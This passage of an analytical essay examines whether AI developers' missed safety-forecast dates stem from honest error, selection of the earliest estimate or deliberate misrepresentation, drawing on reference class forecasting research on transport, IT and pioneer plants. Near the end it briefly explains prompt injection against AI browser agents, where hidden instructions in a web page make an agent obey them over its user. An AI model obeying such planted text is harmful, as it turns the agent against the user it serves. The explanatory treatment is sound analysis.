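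Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that the fat tail in overruns comes from dependence between software components. They simulated projects with 300 components. About half had no links to others, while one was linked to 25 others and another to 75. An overrun began in a random component and spread along the links. The simulated projects produced a fat tail much like the real one, which shows only that dependence could cause the pattern. If it does, a safeguard that relies on several other teams' unfinished tools has a higher risk of extreme delay than one with no such dependencies.

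The real record is probably worse than these figures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for data, and 29 agreed. Firms that track their projects carefully may also run them better. The sample also leaves out projects that their sponsors cancelled. An earlier study by Little, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, found that 106 software projects at one company took on average twice as long as estimated.

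xAI's safety framework shows how much the choice of class matters. Its slip ratio of 2.1 is well beyond the 80th percentile for IT projects worldwide, so by that standard the delay was unusual. It is within the 80th percentile for British IT projects, which makes it look like an ordinary late one. Neither class is an obvious match for a company writing a policy document.

### Borrowing from first-of-a-kind plants

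For safety work that uses untried methods, a better comparison may be industrial plants with new technology. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, studied 44 chemical and energy plants for RAND, an American research institute. Most used a process that was new to industry. Estimators conventionally assumed that their earliest figures would be within 40 percent of the actual cost, but the earliest estimates for these plants averaged 49 percent of the final cost. Estimates improved as the engineering advanced, and the last ones averaged 93 percent.

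Finished plants often worked badly. Merrow and colleagues had output records for 43 of them. In the second half of the first year after start-up, when the initial repairs should have been over, 44 percent ran below three-quarters of their design capacity, and 23 percent ran below half. Hess found in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* (1985) that innovative plants typically took four or five years to overcome their basic performance problems.

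This class has no slip ratios because Merrow and colleagues compared costs and output, not dates, with expectations. It is useful for the other kind of safety forecast, which is about how well something will work. In a record of dates, a filter for dangerous questions would count as a success if the developer released it on the promised day, even if it stopped far fewer such questions than forecast.

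Merrow and colleagues also showed how to adjust for novelty without finding perfectly matched projects. Other things being equal, each processing step that was new to industry lowered a plant's output by about 10 percentage points. Together with three other facts about the plant, such as whether it handled solids, the number of new steps accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in output. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, since the researchers selected the four facts from a longer list by testing them on the same 43 plants. Still, the owners could have known all four early in development. Inflation, new regulations and bad weather, which people in the industry often blamed, were not the main causes of the cost overruns.

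An outsider could similarly count how many parts of a planned safeguard have never worked in a commercial product. This assumes that novelty causes trouble in software as it does in chemistry. It also requires a measure of success as clear as tonnes per day, which most safeguards lack.

### When the work may never finish

Drug development is a gloomier comparison. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials goes on to win approval. To use this class for AI safety is to assume that a team is testing whether an idea works at all, as it does when it looks for a reliable way to detect deception inside a model. The slip ratio is then only half of the answer, because many of the attempts never end in success. The full calculation is

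chance of success by a date = share of projects that ever succeed × share of those successes that come by that date

If 10 percent of similar projects never finish, a forecaster who wants a date with a four-in-five chance of being met must use the 89th percentile of completion times among those that did, since 0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.8. If more than 20 percent never finish, no date gives a four-in-five chance. In Kahneman's curriculum story, about 40 percent of the comparable groups gave up, so the chance of ever finishing was only about 60 percent. The 40 percent figure was one expert's recollection, but it illustrates the risk of abandonment that a record of only finished projects leaves out. Applying a slip ratio from IT projects to Anthropic's 2027 target for interpretability would give a precise date for a result that may never be achieved.

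### The developers' own record

A developer's own earlier goals should make the best reference class, since they involve the same people and the same habits of announcing things. Some evidence from construction supports this. Oxford Global Projects describes a comparison in which Batselier and Vanhoucke tried several reference classes on 56 projects. The narrowest class, which contained projects by the same company, produced the most accurate cost forecasts.

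But no AI developer has enough finished cases for this method, which Oxford Global Projects says needs at least 20 projects. xAI has supplied one exact slip ratio, and most of the other dated promises that companies have clearly met were promises to publish documents. Pooling all the developers' cases would give a larger sample, but it would mix careful forecasters with careless ones and policy papers with research.

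In a young field, finished projects are also a misleading sample. Suppose developers set 20 goals in January 2025 and forecast one year for each, but ten take one year and ten take four. At the end of 2026, the ten late projects would still be under way, and every finished project would have a slip ratio of one. An analyst who used only finished projects would conclude that the developers were excellent forecasters.

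### A record made with older tools

AI systems now do part of the safety research, so a developer could argue that delays in projects from before this change are irrelevant. If a team's tools double its speed halfway through a project, the team may well beat a date it set before the speedup.

The slip ratio, though, measures how wrong forecasts were, not how fast people worked. A team that expects its tools to save six months will take six months off its forecast, and it can be as overoptimistic about the tools as about anything else. In the IT data, cost overruns did not change significantly over 13 years in which programming tools improved a great deal. That is weak evidence about the present, because tools are now changing faster. More capable models can also make the task harder, since a safeguard that was adequate for last year's model may not be adequate for the next one. The direction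 of the error is therefore hard to guess, so an honest forecaster should widen the range rather than move the middle of it.

### Choosing a flattering class

Two people can follow the steps correctly and still reach different results for the same 12-month forecast. A developer defending the forecast can choose IT projects worldwide, take the median, and report that no correction is needed, while a critic can choose British IT projects, take the 80th percentile, and report 28.8 months. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that picking the reference class "involves both art and science" and that finding valid data is the hardest part of the method.

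Statistical tests can settle some disputes about whether two groups of projects belong in the same class. Oxford Global Projects found no significant difference between the overruns of bridges and tunnels, so it treats them as one class. But these tests can miss real differences when there are few cases. Oxford Global Projects had cost data for only six British bridges and tunnels. Their median overrun was 51 percent, compared with 20 percent for all countries, yet the difference was not statistically significant. AI safety has so few cases that a test would find no significant difference between almost any two groups.

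The data on past projects can also be biased. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that a project often has several estimates and several versions of its final cost, and that managers may give researchers the pair that makes the overrun look smallest. A developer that has revised a forecast date twice can likewise choose which of the three dates to compare with the outcome. The Department for Transport limited this freedom by fixing the classes and the uplifts before any promoter applied for money, but nobody has yet done the same for AI safety.

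### The same correction for honest and dishonest forecasts

Suppose that one developer sincerely expects to finish a safeguard in 12 months, while another privately expects to need 18 but also announces 12. Multiplying by the illustrative median ratio of 1.3 gives both a corrected duration of 15.6 months. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* counts this as a strength, because the method is based directly on outcomes and so avoids both sincere and deliberate bias. The correction helps a customer who needs a date to plan around, but it doesn't show whether the developer was honest. Past overruns in the reference class don't show this either, because they may have come from error, deceit or both.

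A forecaster's refusal to use the method is weak evidence of misrepresentation. A forecaster who wants a misleading number has no reason to correct it, but honest forecasters rarely used the method either. Flyvbjerg and various colleagues had reviewed several hundred transport forecasts, and none was a reference class forecast, so failing to consult the record is about as likely under either explanation.

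The evidence of misrepresentation is stronger when the forecaster can be shown to have known the record. After Ove Arup's review, the promoters of the Edinburgh tram line could no longer claim not to know how estimates like theirs usually turned out. A developer would be in the same position if its own staff had calculated how late its previous safeguards were. It might still have a good reason to expect better this time. Going by the British rules, that reason would be evidence that it now manages the risks better than the projects in the class did. If it repeats an uncorrected date without such evidence, it has ignored a record it knew. This still doesn't prove deceit, since Kahneman's curriculum expert did much the same, apparently in good faith.

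## What the pattern of errors can show

One missed date is weak evidence about a developer's honesty, but a long series of dates might be stronger evidence. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl used a similarly long record in 2002 to argue that transport planners lie. They assumed that honest errors fall about equally on both sides of the truth and shrink as forecasters gain experience.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested both premises on their 258 projects. If overruns and underruns were equally common, chance would produce such a lopsided record less than once in a thousand samples. The underestimates also missed the final cost by more than the overestimates did. To look for learning, the researchers checked whether overruns changed with the year of the decision to build, which they had for 111 projects. They found no significant trend, since chance alone would produce one at least as strong 22 percent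 of the time. For the year of completion, which they had for 246 projects, the figure was 28 percent.

The transport record fails both tests. That counts against the planners' honesty only if honest forecasters really behave as the premises say.

### Honest forecasts that are usually late

A task can run late by more than it can finish early. One planned for 12 months can't finish 13 months early, but it can easily finish 13 months late. As a result, the most likely finish date for a task is often earlier than the date by which it has an even chance of being done.

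Suppose a safeguard has an even chance of being ready within 12 months and a two-thirds chance of taking between 7 and 20 months. If the durations follow a lognormal curve, a common model for lopsided quantities, the most likely duration is a little over 9 months. A team that truthfully announces the most likely date has a 69 percent chance of being late. If the two-thirds range is instead about 4 to 33 months, the same team has an 84 percent chance of being late.

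Errors in cost estimates are skewed too, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues stress in their later work. Eliasson followed the estimates for 292 Swedish road and rail investments through planning and construction. From a project's first appearance in the national plan until it was ready to start, the most common change in estimated cost was around zero. The average estimate rose because a minority of projects became far more expensive. Many of the first estimates could therefore have been honest statements of the most likely cost.

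Such a number can still mislead people who take it for an average. When the company behind the Channel tunnel sold shares in 1987, its prospectus described 10 percent as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. *The Economist* remarked that anyone who had bought shares thinking the estimate was the average of the possible outcomes had, in effect, been deceived. AI developers seldom say whether a date is the most likely one or one they have an even chance of meeting, so outsiders don't know how often to expect a miss.

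### Why honest errors can last

The second premise has a statistical weakness, because failing to find a trend does not show that there was none, especially when the data vary this much. The overruns had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, so someone comparing the older half of the 111 projects with the newer half would miss a true fall of 10 points in the average overrun about three times in four.

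Learning also requires feedback. A planner who forecasts the cost of a metro may have changed jobs long before it opens, and nobody may ever compare the forecast with the actual cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that promoters had learned over the 70 years that underestimating costs benefits them. This would explain why forecasts did not improve, but so would a profession that rarely checked its results.

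Cost overruns have fallen where outsiders started to check the estimates. Eliasson cites research showing that external reviews of initial estimates sharply reduced overruns in Norway, and that overruns also fell in Britain after it adopted reference class forecasting. Andalib and Mills, in *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, describe Norwegian projects that on average finished slightly under budget after such reviews. The improvement shows that large overruns are avoidable, but it is weak evidence about whether the earlier estimates were honest, because a reviewer both corrects careless forecasters and deters dishonest ones.

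### The dispute over causes

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attack the whole argument. They accept that overruns are common and that deception and unjustified optimism affect some estimates, but deny that anyone has shown these to be the main causes. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, summarises their objections, which concern the sample, the baseline, changes of scope and the inference from error to lying. Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied later that year.

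The sample contained 167 roads, 58 railways and 33 bridges and tunnels. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui thought these were far too few to represent the many thousands of projects built over the same period. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that a sample need not grow with the population, just as an opinion poll needs no more respondents in the United States than in Iceland. They added that larger samples of 806 and 2,062 projects had confirmed the result.

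They are right about size, but a large sample can still be unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used every project with reliable data, and said in 2002 that these were probably not typical. They think the missing projects did worse, because managers with embarrassing overruns have a reason to withhold their figures. That is plausible, but nobody can check it without the missing data. The two larger samples also grew out of the original one, so they don't independently confirm its results.

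Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also cited an Australian study by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, in which 66 percent of projects finished on or under budget. The reply's criticism of this study is convincing. The Grattan researchers had no early cost data for 68 percent of the projects and assumed that none of these had overrun at that stage. They also removed 56 of the worst overruns from a database of 542 projects. Among 51 projects for which they gathered the data themselves, 65 percent overran, by an average of 52 percent. Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian projects found overruns in 95 percent.

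People who disagree about baselines are partly asking different questions, but in Sweden the choice of baseline makes a large difference. Eliasson found that cost estimates rose by 28 percent on average from early to late planning, but by only 7 percent from the go-ahead for construction to the final cost, so looking only at the last stage would miss the larger increase. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Large and systematic cost increases in government infrastructure investments* (2021) accuses the country's transport administration of systematically underestimating the cost of new projects.

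Changes of scope are harder to resolve. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui point to a school of thought that blames overruns on changes to a project between conception and completion. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that such changes raise costs, but regard them as a symptom. They argue that planners know from experience that projects grow but still underestimate the growth because of optimism or political pressure. On this view, a forecast that left no room for changes was already biased when the planner made it.

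Andalib and Mills describe a study of 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns, which can support both sides. Costs rose by an average of about 350 percent before construction and 45 percent during it. A plan to upgrade an old ski jump became two new hills and a large arena for the 2007 world championships. The first estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out major changes to the surrounding roads, which later became a separate project that cost more than the opera house. A table of overruns would not distinguish the ski jump, whose promoters may simply have decided to build something bigger, from the opera house, which needed the roads from the start.

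Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's strongest point is that the 2002 study described plausible motives for deceit, such as competition between cities for federal grants, but did not test whether they had influenced the 258 estimates. They also call the choice between error and lying a false dichotomy. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that they have never treated the two as mutually exclusive, although in 2002 they rejected optimism as a primary cause. By 2018 they were blaming "human bias, psychological and political", which covers both honest and dishonest forecasters.

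The evidence of lying comes from interviews rather than the statistics. One planner told interviewers, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and explained that politicians did not want to hear that the budget was too low. The planner's account counters the claim that there is no evidence of deception, but it doesn't show how many of the 258 estimates were deceptive.

A further exchange in 2019 did not resolve the dispute. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argued that flawed methods had produced the evidence for the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, complained that their critics had silently corrected one of 14 statistical errors and ignored the other 13. Neither side denies that final costs often exceed early estimates. It is still unclear how much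 of the excess comes from optimism, lying or real changes to the project, and most later research can't settle the question. Of 108 papers that Andalib and Mills reviewed, 61 percent relied on asking people which causes they considered important, and planners who had lied would be unlikely to name lying as a main cause.

### How choosing among honest estimates makes dates too early

Both camps mostly study projects that somebody chose to build, and the choice itself can create a one-sided record. Eliasson and Fosgerau give each candidate project a true payoff X and an estimated payoff Y. Across all the candidates, the errors average zero:

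E(Y − X) = 0

A decision maker is more likely to pick projects with a high Y. Among the projects picked, the average error is then positive:

E(Y − X, given that the project was picked) > 0

Flattering errors help a project to get picked, while the projects with unflattering errors never get built, so nobody discovers those errors.

The same thing can happen to a safety date. Suppose three teams at a company independently estimate when a safeguard will be ready. Their estimates are unbiased and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 months. The company announces the earliest. On average, the lowest of three such estimates is 0.85 standard deviations below the true value, so

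average error = 0.85 × 6 months ≈ 5 months too early

If a company asks three teams for independent estimates, each equally likely to be too early or too late, and announces the earliest, it will miss that date 87.5 percent of the time. The date is too early unless all three estimates are too late, which happens one time in eight. The company can therefore miss most of its dates even though no team is biased and nobody lies, and consulting more teams makes a miss more likely.

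| Teams consulted | Average error of the earliest estimate | Share of dates missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50 percent |
| 2 | 3.4 months too early | 75 percent |
| 3 | 5.1 months too early | 87.5 percent |
| 5 | 7.0 months too early | 97 percent |
| 10 | 9.2 months too early | 99.9 percent |

Real teams share assumptions and colleagues, so their errors are rarely independent. If the three teams' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average error would fall from 5.1 months to 3.6. The company could also have announced the mean of the three estimates, which would have been right on average. An executive who announces the earliest estimate without realising that it is usually too early has made an honest mistake.

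Eliasson and Fosgerau tested whether selection could produce errors as large as the real ones. They took 461 projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan, treated the official costs and benefits as true, and added random errors to produce estimates. They then picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the random errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the picked projects overran by about 15 percent on average. With a standard deviation of 50 percent, the average overrun was about 30 percent, slightly more than the 28 percent in the 2002 study. Selection could therefore account for the whole average overrun if honest estimates were that imprecise. They write that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

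The result that picking the most favourable estimates adds bias is stated slightly too broadly, for any estimates whose errors average zero across the candidates. Some forecasters pull an unusually favourable estimate back towards the typical result before using it. If they pull it back by the right amount, picking the best estimates adds no bias. A developer that knows it chooses among estimates can therefore correct for the bias this would add.

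Eliasson and Fosgerau also propose a way to detect selection using only finished projects. If the size of the random errors does not depend on how good a project is, the selected projects with the best true payoffs should show the smallest bias, because they needed less luck to be selected. For safety dates, the safeguards that were quickest to build should show the shortest delays. But lying could produce the same pattern, because a promoter with a weak project has to exaggerate more to get it approved than a promoter with a strong one.

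### How many safety dates would be enough

To test whether a developer's safety forecasts are one-sided, researchers would need a complete list of its dated forecasts, drawn up before anyone knew the results. They would then count the missed dates. If the true rate were 86 percent, as in transport, about 15 forecasts would usually be enough to rule out a rate of 50 percent. If it were 70 percent, as with the thesis students, they would need about 50 forecasts.

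These numbers hold only if each forecast goes right or wrong independently. But a shortage of computing power or a sudden product launch can delay all of a company's safety projects at once. If forecasts from the same company had a correlation of 0.3, then 50 forecasts spread evenly over five companies would provide only about as much information as 14 independent ones.

Commitments such as the Seoul pledge are unsuitable for this test. A company that finishes its safety framework in October may hold it back until the February deadline, so outsiders can see when work is late but not when it is early. The record would look one-sided even if the companies' private forecasts were balanced.

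Testing whether a developer has learned to forecast better takes even more data. Suppose a developer's typical slip ratio really fell from 1.5 to 1.2 between two periods, and that two-thirds of the ratios in each period lay between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical one. Researchers would need about 80 forecasts from each period to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. The forecasts would also have to cover work of similar difficulty, because a developer that moves from writing policies to solving research problems could become a better forecaster and still be late more often.

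To test for selection, researchers would need the estimates that the company did not announce, which companies rarely publish. If the rejected estimates were too late by about as much as the announced ones were too early, selection would be a good explanation. Outsiders can also select estimates. If five developers honestly estimate when they will have some safeguard and a minister remembers only the earliest date, the minister will probably be disappointed, even though each company published its only estimate.

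The present record falls far short of this. The clear misses are two predictions about hallucinations and xAI's date for its updated framework, if we count the company's plan as a forecast. These three are not a fair sample, because they attracted attention partly by failing. They also mix a policy document with unsolved research problems and come from different forecasters. Even if they were a fair sample, a forecaster with an even chance of meeting each date would miss all three one time in eight.

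### Why a one-sided record can't establish intent

Imagine that researchers did collect several hundred comparable safety dates. Each explanation makes a different prediction about them, but the predictions overlap.

| How the forecasts came about | Does the developer miss most dates? | What happens as it gains experience |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimates, published without selection | No, about half | Errors shrink on both sides |
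| Honest "most likely" dates | Yes | Delays shrink if the work becomes more predictable |
| Unbiased estimates, of which the company announces the earliest | Yes | Delays shrink if the estimates become more precise |
| Sincere optimism | Yes | Delays shrink if forecasters check their results |
| Deliberate misrepresentation | Yes | Delays continue for as long as early dates pay |

If the developer had missed most of its dates, researchers could reject the idea that it published unbiased even-odds estimates without selection, and anyone relying on its next date should add time to it. But all the other explanations would remain possible. Persistent delays would count somewhat against a developer that claimed to study its past mistakes, but they could equally come from one that never looked at them.

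Even a very long record may not be enough to tell an honest company from a dishonest one. Suppose a second company also consults three teams, whose estimates have the same independent and unbiased errors. It averages the estimates to get a date it has good reason to believe, but deliberately announces one five months earlier. It misses its dates by about five months on average, just like the company that innocently announced the earliest estimate. The dishonest company misses about 93 percent of its dates and the honest one 87.5 percent. Someone who only counted missed dates would need roughly 250 of them to tell the two apart, and would already have to know that these were the only two possibilities.

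## Who gains from a hopeful forecast

Two companies can miss their forecast dates equally often even though only one of them is lying, so it helps to ask who gained from the forecasts. The answer is weak evidence by itself, because nearly every AI developer, honest or not, would benefit if people believed its safeguards were coming soon. Motive is more informative when its strength varies, because researchers can then check whether forecasts are more hopeful when a developer has more to gain from an early date.

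### Five conditions that favour deception

In *Delusion and Deception*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues identify every pair of principal and agent in a project. Their example is a tunnel that a local government wants to build with state money. Taxpayers rely on the state government to spend well, the state government relies on the local government for a fair estimate, and the local government relies on its planners and contractors. They then check five conditions for each pair.

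| Condition | In public works | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Differing interests | A city wants the grant more than it wants an accurate budget | A developer gains customers from an early date, while other people bear much of the harm if the safeguard is late |
| Unequal information | The city knows more about the likely cost than the ministry that pays | The developer knows how many people are working on the safeguard and how the tests are going |
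| Differing attitudes to risk | A cautious funder rejects risky plans, so managers play down the risks | A cautious hospital won't buy a model with doubtful safeguards, so the seller plays down the doubts |
| Differing time horizons | Politicians face an election every four years or so, but a large project commonly takes 10 to 15 | An executive may change jobs before a research forecast falls due |
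| Diffuse accountability | So many people shape a project that nobody takes the blame | Researchers, executives and the press office can each blame the others |

Some safety forecasts meet these five conditions much better than others. The condition about time horizons hardly applied when xAI gave itself three months to update its framework. It applied more to Mustafa Suleyman's forecast about hallucinations, because he had moved from Inflection AI to Microsoft before the forecast fell due. Even a forecast that meets all five conditions may be honest, because they describe only the temptation and opportunity to mislead.

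### Incentives and the chance to learn

People who can't learn from their mistakes may make large errors without wanting to mislead anyone. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore sort forecasts by whether the forecaster's incentives match the audience's and by how good a chance the forecaster has to learn.

| | Good chance to learn | Poor chance to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives aligned | Few errors: weather forecasts | Delusion: start-ups |
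| Incentives misaligned | Deception: release dates for computer games | Delusion and deception: rail projects, one-off concert halls, pioneer process plants |

Meteorologists have no reason to lie, and they soon find out whether they were right. Founders who own most of their company would mainly be deceiving themselves, and many do. A third of them consider success certain, although more than 80 percent of such ventures fail. Computer game companies release titles often enough to know how long the work takes, yet they keep announcing dates they miss. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think they do this to stop customers from buying a competitor's game. The owners of pioneer plants have similar incentives when they build ordinary process plants, but they build pioneer plants less often and so learn less about them.

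The researchers placed these examples in the grid by reasoning about them, not by measuring incentives or learning. The placement of the game companies is the most doubtful, because people who have a chance to learn don't always learn. The thesis students who missed their own predicted dates, for example, had presumably handed in dozens of assignments before. The grid is still useful for deciding which explanation to investigate first.

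### Why rail forecasts differ from road forecasts

The best evidence that incentives affect forecasts comes from comparing railways with roads. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared forecast and actual traffic in the opening year of 27 rail and 183 road projects. Rail passenger numbers were on average 40 percent below the forecast, or 51 percent below if two unusual German lines are left out. Road traffic was on average 9.5 percent above the forecast. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent, but they erred in both directions.

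Rail projects typically compete for grants from a limited national budget, so a city with a modest forecast may lose the money to a city with a bolder one. Road money usually comes as a block grant, and individual roads do not compete for it directly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected the stated causes of forecasting errors in 234 rail and road projects. Deliberately slanted forecasts were given as a main cause in 25 percent of the rail cases and in none of the road cases.

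This comparison is better evidence than motive alone because general human optimism should affect road and rail planners equally. If rail forecasts are far more hopeful, something specific to rail must be responsible. Competition for money is a good candidate, but planners also forecast fewer railways, so they have less chance to learn, and politicians who want people to drive less may prefer a high passenger forecast.

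Even if competition is responsible, forecasters need not have lied, since motivated reasoning and the selection effect could also make the winning forecasts too high. Only the stated causes point specifically to deceit, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that some came from project managers and others from a mix of managers and researchers, whose accounts the data do not separate. A researcher who already suspected rail promoters of lying could have added to the 25 percent, while a manager who had lied would probably have named another cause.

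Danish road forecasts from the same study show how large an apparently innocent error can be. Traffic fell during the oil crises of the 1970s, and forecasters adjusted their models as if the fall would last. They kept those assumptions after traffic recovered, and their average error grew from 3 to 55 percent in about a decade. The forecasts were too low, whereas someone trying to justify a new road would want them to be high. An investigator should therefore check whether an error favors the forecaster's interests, as well as how large it is.

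### An AI developer's audiences

An AI developer makes safety forecasts to several audiences, and its incentives differ for each.

| Who forecasts to whom | What an early date could gain | What could favour a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership to the public | Calm while the company releases stronger models | Fear of embarrassment over a missed date |
| Leadership to regulators | An argument that a new law is unnecessary | An argument for a law that would also bind competitors |
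| Leadership to investors | Confidence that safety work won't delay products | Legal duties that come with selling shares |
| Leadership to customers | A sale before the safeguard exists | Complaints and lost renewals |
| Leadership to staff | Keeping employees who might leave over safety | The respect of colleagues who can see the real progress |
| Safety team to leadership | Continued funding for the project | More time and staff |

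Staff are probably the hardest audience to mislead, because many of them can see how the work is going. But leaders may depend on a safety team to tell them. A manager in British transport told Flyvbjerg that most decent consultants reject obviously bad projects, but that many have an incentive to keep doubtful ones going. A safety team whose funding is due for review could have a similar incentive. If it tells leadership that a safeguard will be ready in June while privately expecting September, an executive who repeats the June date in public is making an honest mistake.

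Observers disagree about what investors want. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts could judge Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. It also raises the possibility that the market will pay extra for a careful company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* says some investors may value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. These are all journalists' expectations, and none is based on a measured effect of safety forecasts on a company's value.

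### Where safety forecasts fit on the grid

The same grid can be applied to safety forecasts, though the placements below are judgements too.

| Forecast | Chance to learn | Incentives | Main suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date of the next regular risk report | Good, because the task recurs every few months | Fairly well aligned, because anyone can see that a report is missing | Neither |
| How well a defence will stop known attacks on a product already on sale | Good, because attackers provide quick feedback | Misaligned, because doubts cost sales | Deception |
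| A safety team's private estimate for a research result | Poor, because each result comes only once | Fairly well aligned, if no funding depends on the estimate | Delusion |
| A company head's public date for the same result | Poor | Misaligned | Both |

The last two rows concern the same research. A forecaster's incentives can change with the audience even when the work is no easier to predict, so an investigator needs to know who the forecast was for.

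xAI's promise to update its framework within three months is harder to place. Writing a policy is a familiar task, but xAI had never finished a safety framework before. It also had a reason to name an early date, since its draft came out on the Seoul deadline with important numbers missing. Both delusion and deception are therefore plausible, and knowing this does not help much in choosing between them.

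### Reasons to be gloomy

A developer can also gain from a pessimistic forecast. A warning that safeguards will be hard to build helps a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals, and supports a call for regulation. Executives who expect questions about missed dates have another reason to forecast cautiously, but only if outsiders can check whether the dates were met, as they could with xAI's framework but not with Google DeepMind's target.

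Companies may also name an early date to force work to happen. Anthropic gives this as part of its reason for publishing its safety goals. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe planners who said they deliberately underestimated costs to save public money, because they thought contractors would otherwise spend more. The researchers class this as lying, even if the motive was good. A manager who presents a June target as the expected date may win a customer from a competitor that honestly forecast September.

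A company has so many possible motives that an observer can explain almost any forecast afterwards. The observer can say the company chose an early date to reassure people or a late one to look responsible. To avoid this, before looking at the forecasts, researchers should write down whether they expect an incentive to make the predicted date earlier or later.

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, which became public in October 2026, shows why a company's motives are hard to judge. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such warnings look frank because they may frighten buyers away, but they also protect the company against investors who later say they weren't warned. Length is a poor measure of frankness too. Anthropic's section on risks had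 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), but the filing by Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400 words of risks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He believed the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing said little about the risks to anyone other than investors. If Mowshowitz is right, the company describes the same risks differently when it is selling shares. So far this is one experienced reader's opinion, but researchers could test it by asking readers to rate passages from the filing and from Anthropic's other publications without knowing which were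 which.

### Admissions against interest

A forecast that hurts the forecaster is usually more credible than one that helps. In December 2025, OpenAI was already selling Atlas, a browser in which an AI agent can click and type on the user's behalf. That month it wrote that prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI system obeys them instead of its user, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). If OpenAI had only wanted to promote the browser, it could have promised a complete fix.

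The admission hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. Security researchers had demonstrated prompt injection attacks soon after the browser's launch in October, so denying the problem would have been difficult. Brave, which makes a competing browser, had warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable, so admitting the problem did not make OpenAI look worse than its competitors. OpenAI also compared the attacks to scams aimed at people. The Decoder argued that this comparison shifts responsibility onto users, although only OpenAI can provide a technical fix. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the OpenAI post that contained the admission, also advertised the company's automated search for weaknesses.

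OpenAI's admission about prompt injection is still modest evidence that the company is sincere on that subject. It is weak evidence that OpenAI's other safety forecasts are honest, since a company may admit a well-known weakness and hide one that outsiders haven't found. The admission would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had made it before outsiders demonstrated the problem, or if it had applied to OpenAI alone.

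### The same speaker on capability and safety

Some people are hopeful about everything. To allow for this, researchers could compare the same person's forecasts about AI capabilities and AI safety. If a company head was roughly right about capabilities but predicted safeguards far too early, general optimism can't be the whole explanation.

Rough data exist for the capability half of this comparison. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, a slip ratio of 1 to 3. xAI's ratio of 2.1 for its safety framework falls within that range, so it doesn't suggest that developers are more hopeful about safety than about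 capabilities. However, a single policy document is very little evidence.

The leaders look worse under stricter scoring. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tally of the most prominent predictions about AI, counted one success among five settled forecasts. Three of the four failures came from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This is compatible with Todd's result, because the Ledger fails a prediction that comes true six months late, while Todd would count it as nearly right.

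Forecasters outside the companies can also expect progress too soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, made numerical predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to about 75 percent. The forecasters had no AI model to sell, although a dramatic scenario can bring its authors attention. Their error suggests that developers could be optimistic about capabilities without a commercial motive.

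These scores cover capabilities, and Todd's also cover revenue, but nobody has produced a matching score for safety forecasts. A simple comparison would have a further problem, because safety research may be less predictable than capability research. Researchers could correct for this with forecasts by outsiders who have nothing to gain from either:

excess optimism about safety = (developer's safety slip ratio ÷ developer's capability slip ratio) ÷ (outsiders' safety slip ratio ÷ outsiders' capability slip ratio)

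Suppose a developer's typical slip ratios are 2.4 for safety and 1.5 for capabilities, so the first is 1.6 times the second. If the outsiders' ratios are 1.6 and 1.0, dividing the developer's 1.6 by theirs gives 1, and the difficulty of safety work explains the whole difference. If the outsiders' ratios are 1.2 and 1.0, the result is about 1.3, and the developer has been too hopeful about safety in particular. The cause could still be innocent, because a company that moves engineers from a safeguard to a new model will find its capability dates easier to meet and its safety dates harder, even if it forecast both honestly.

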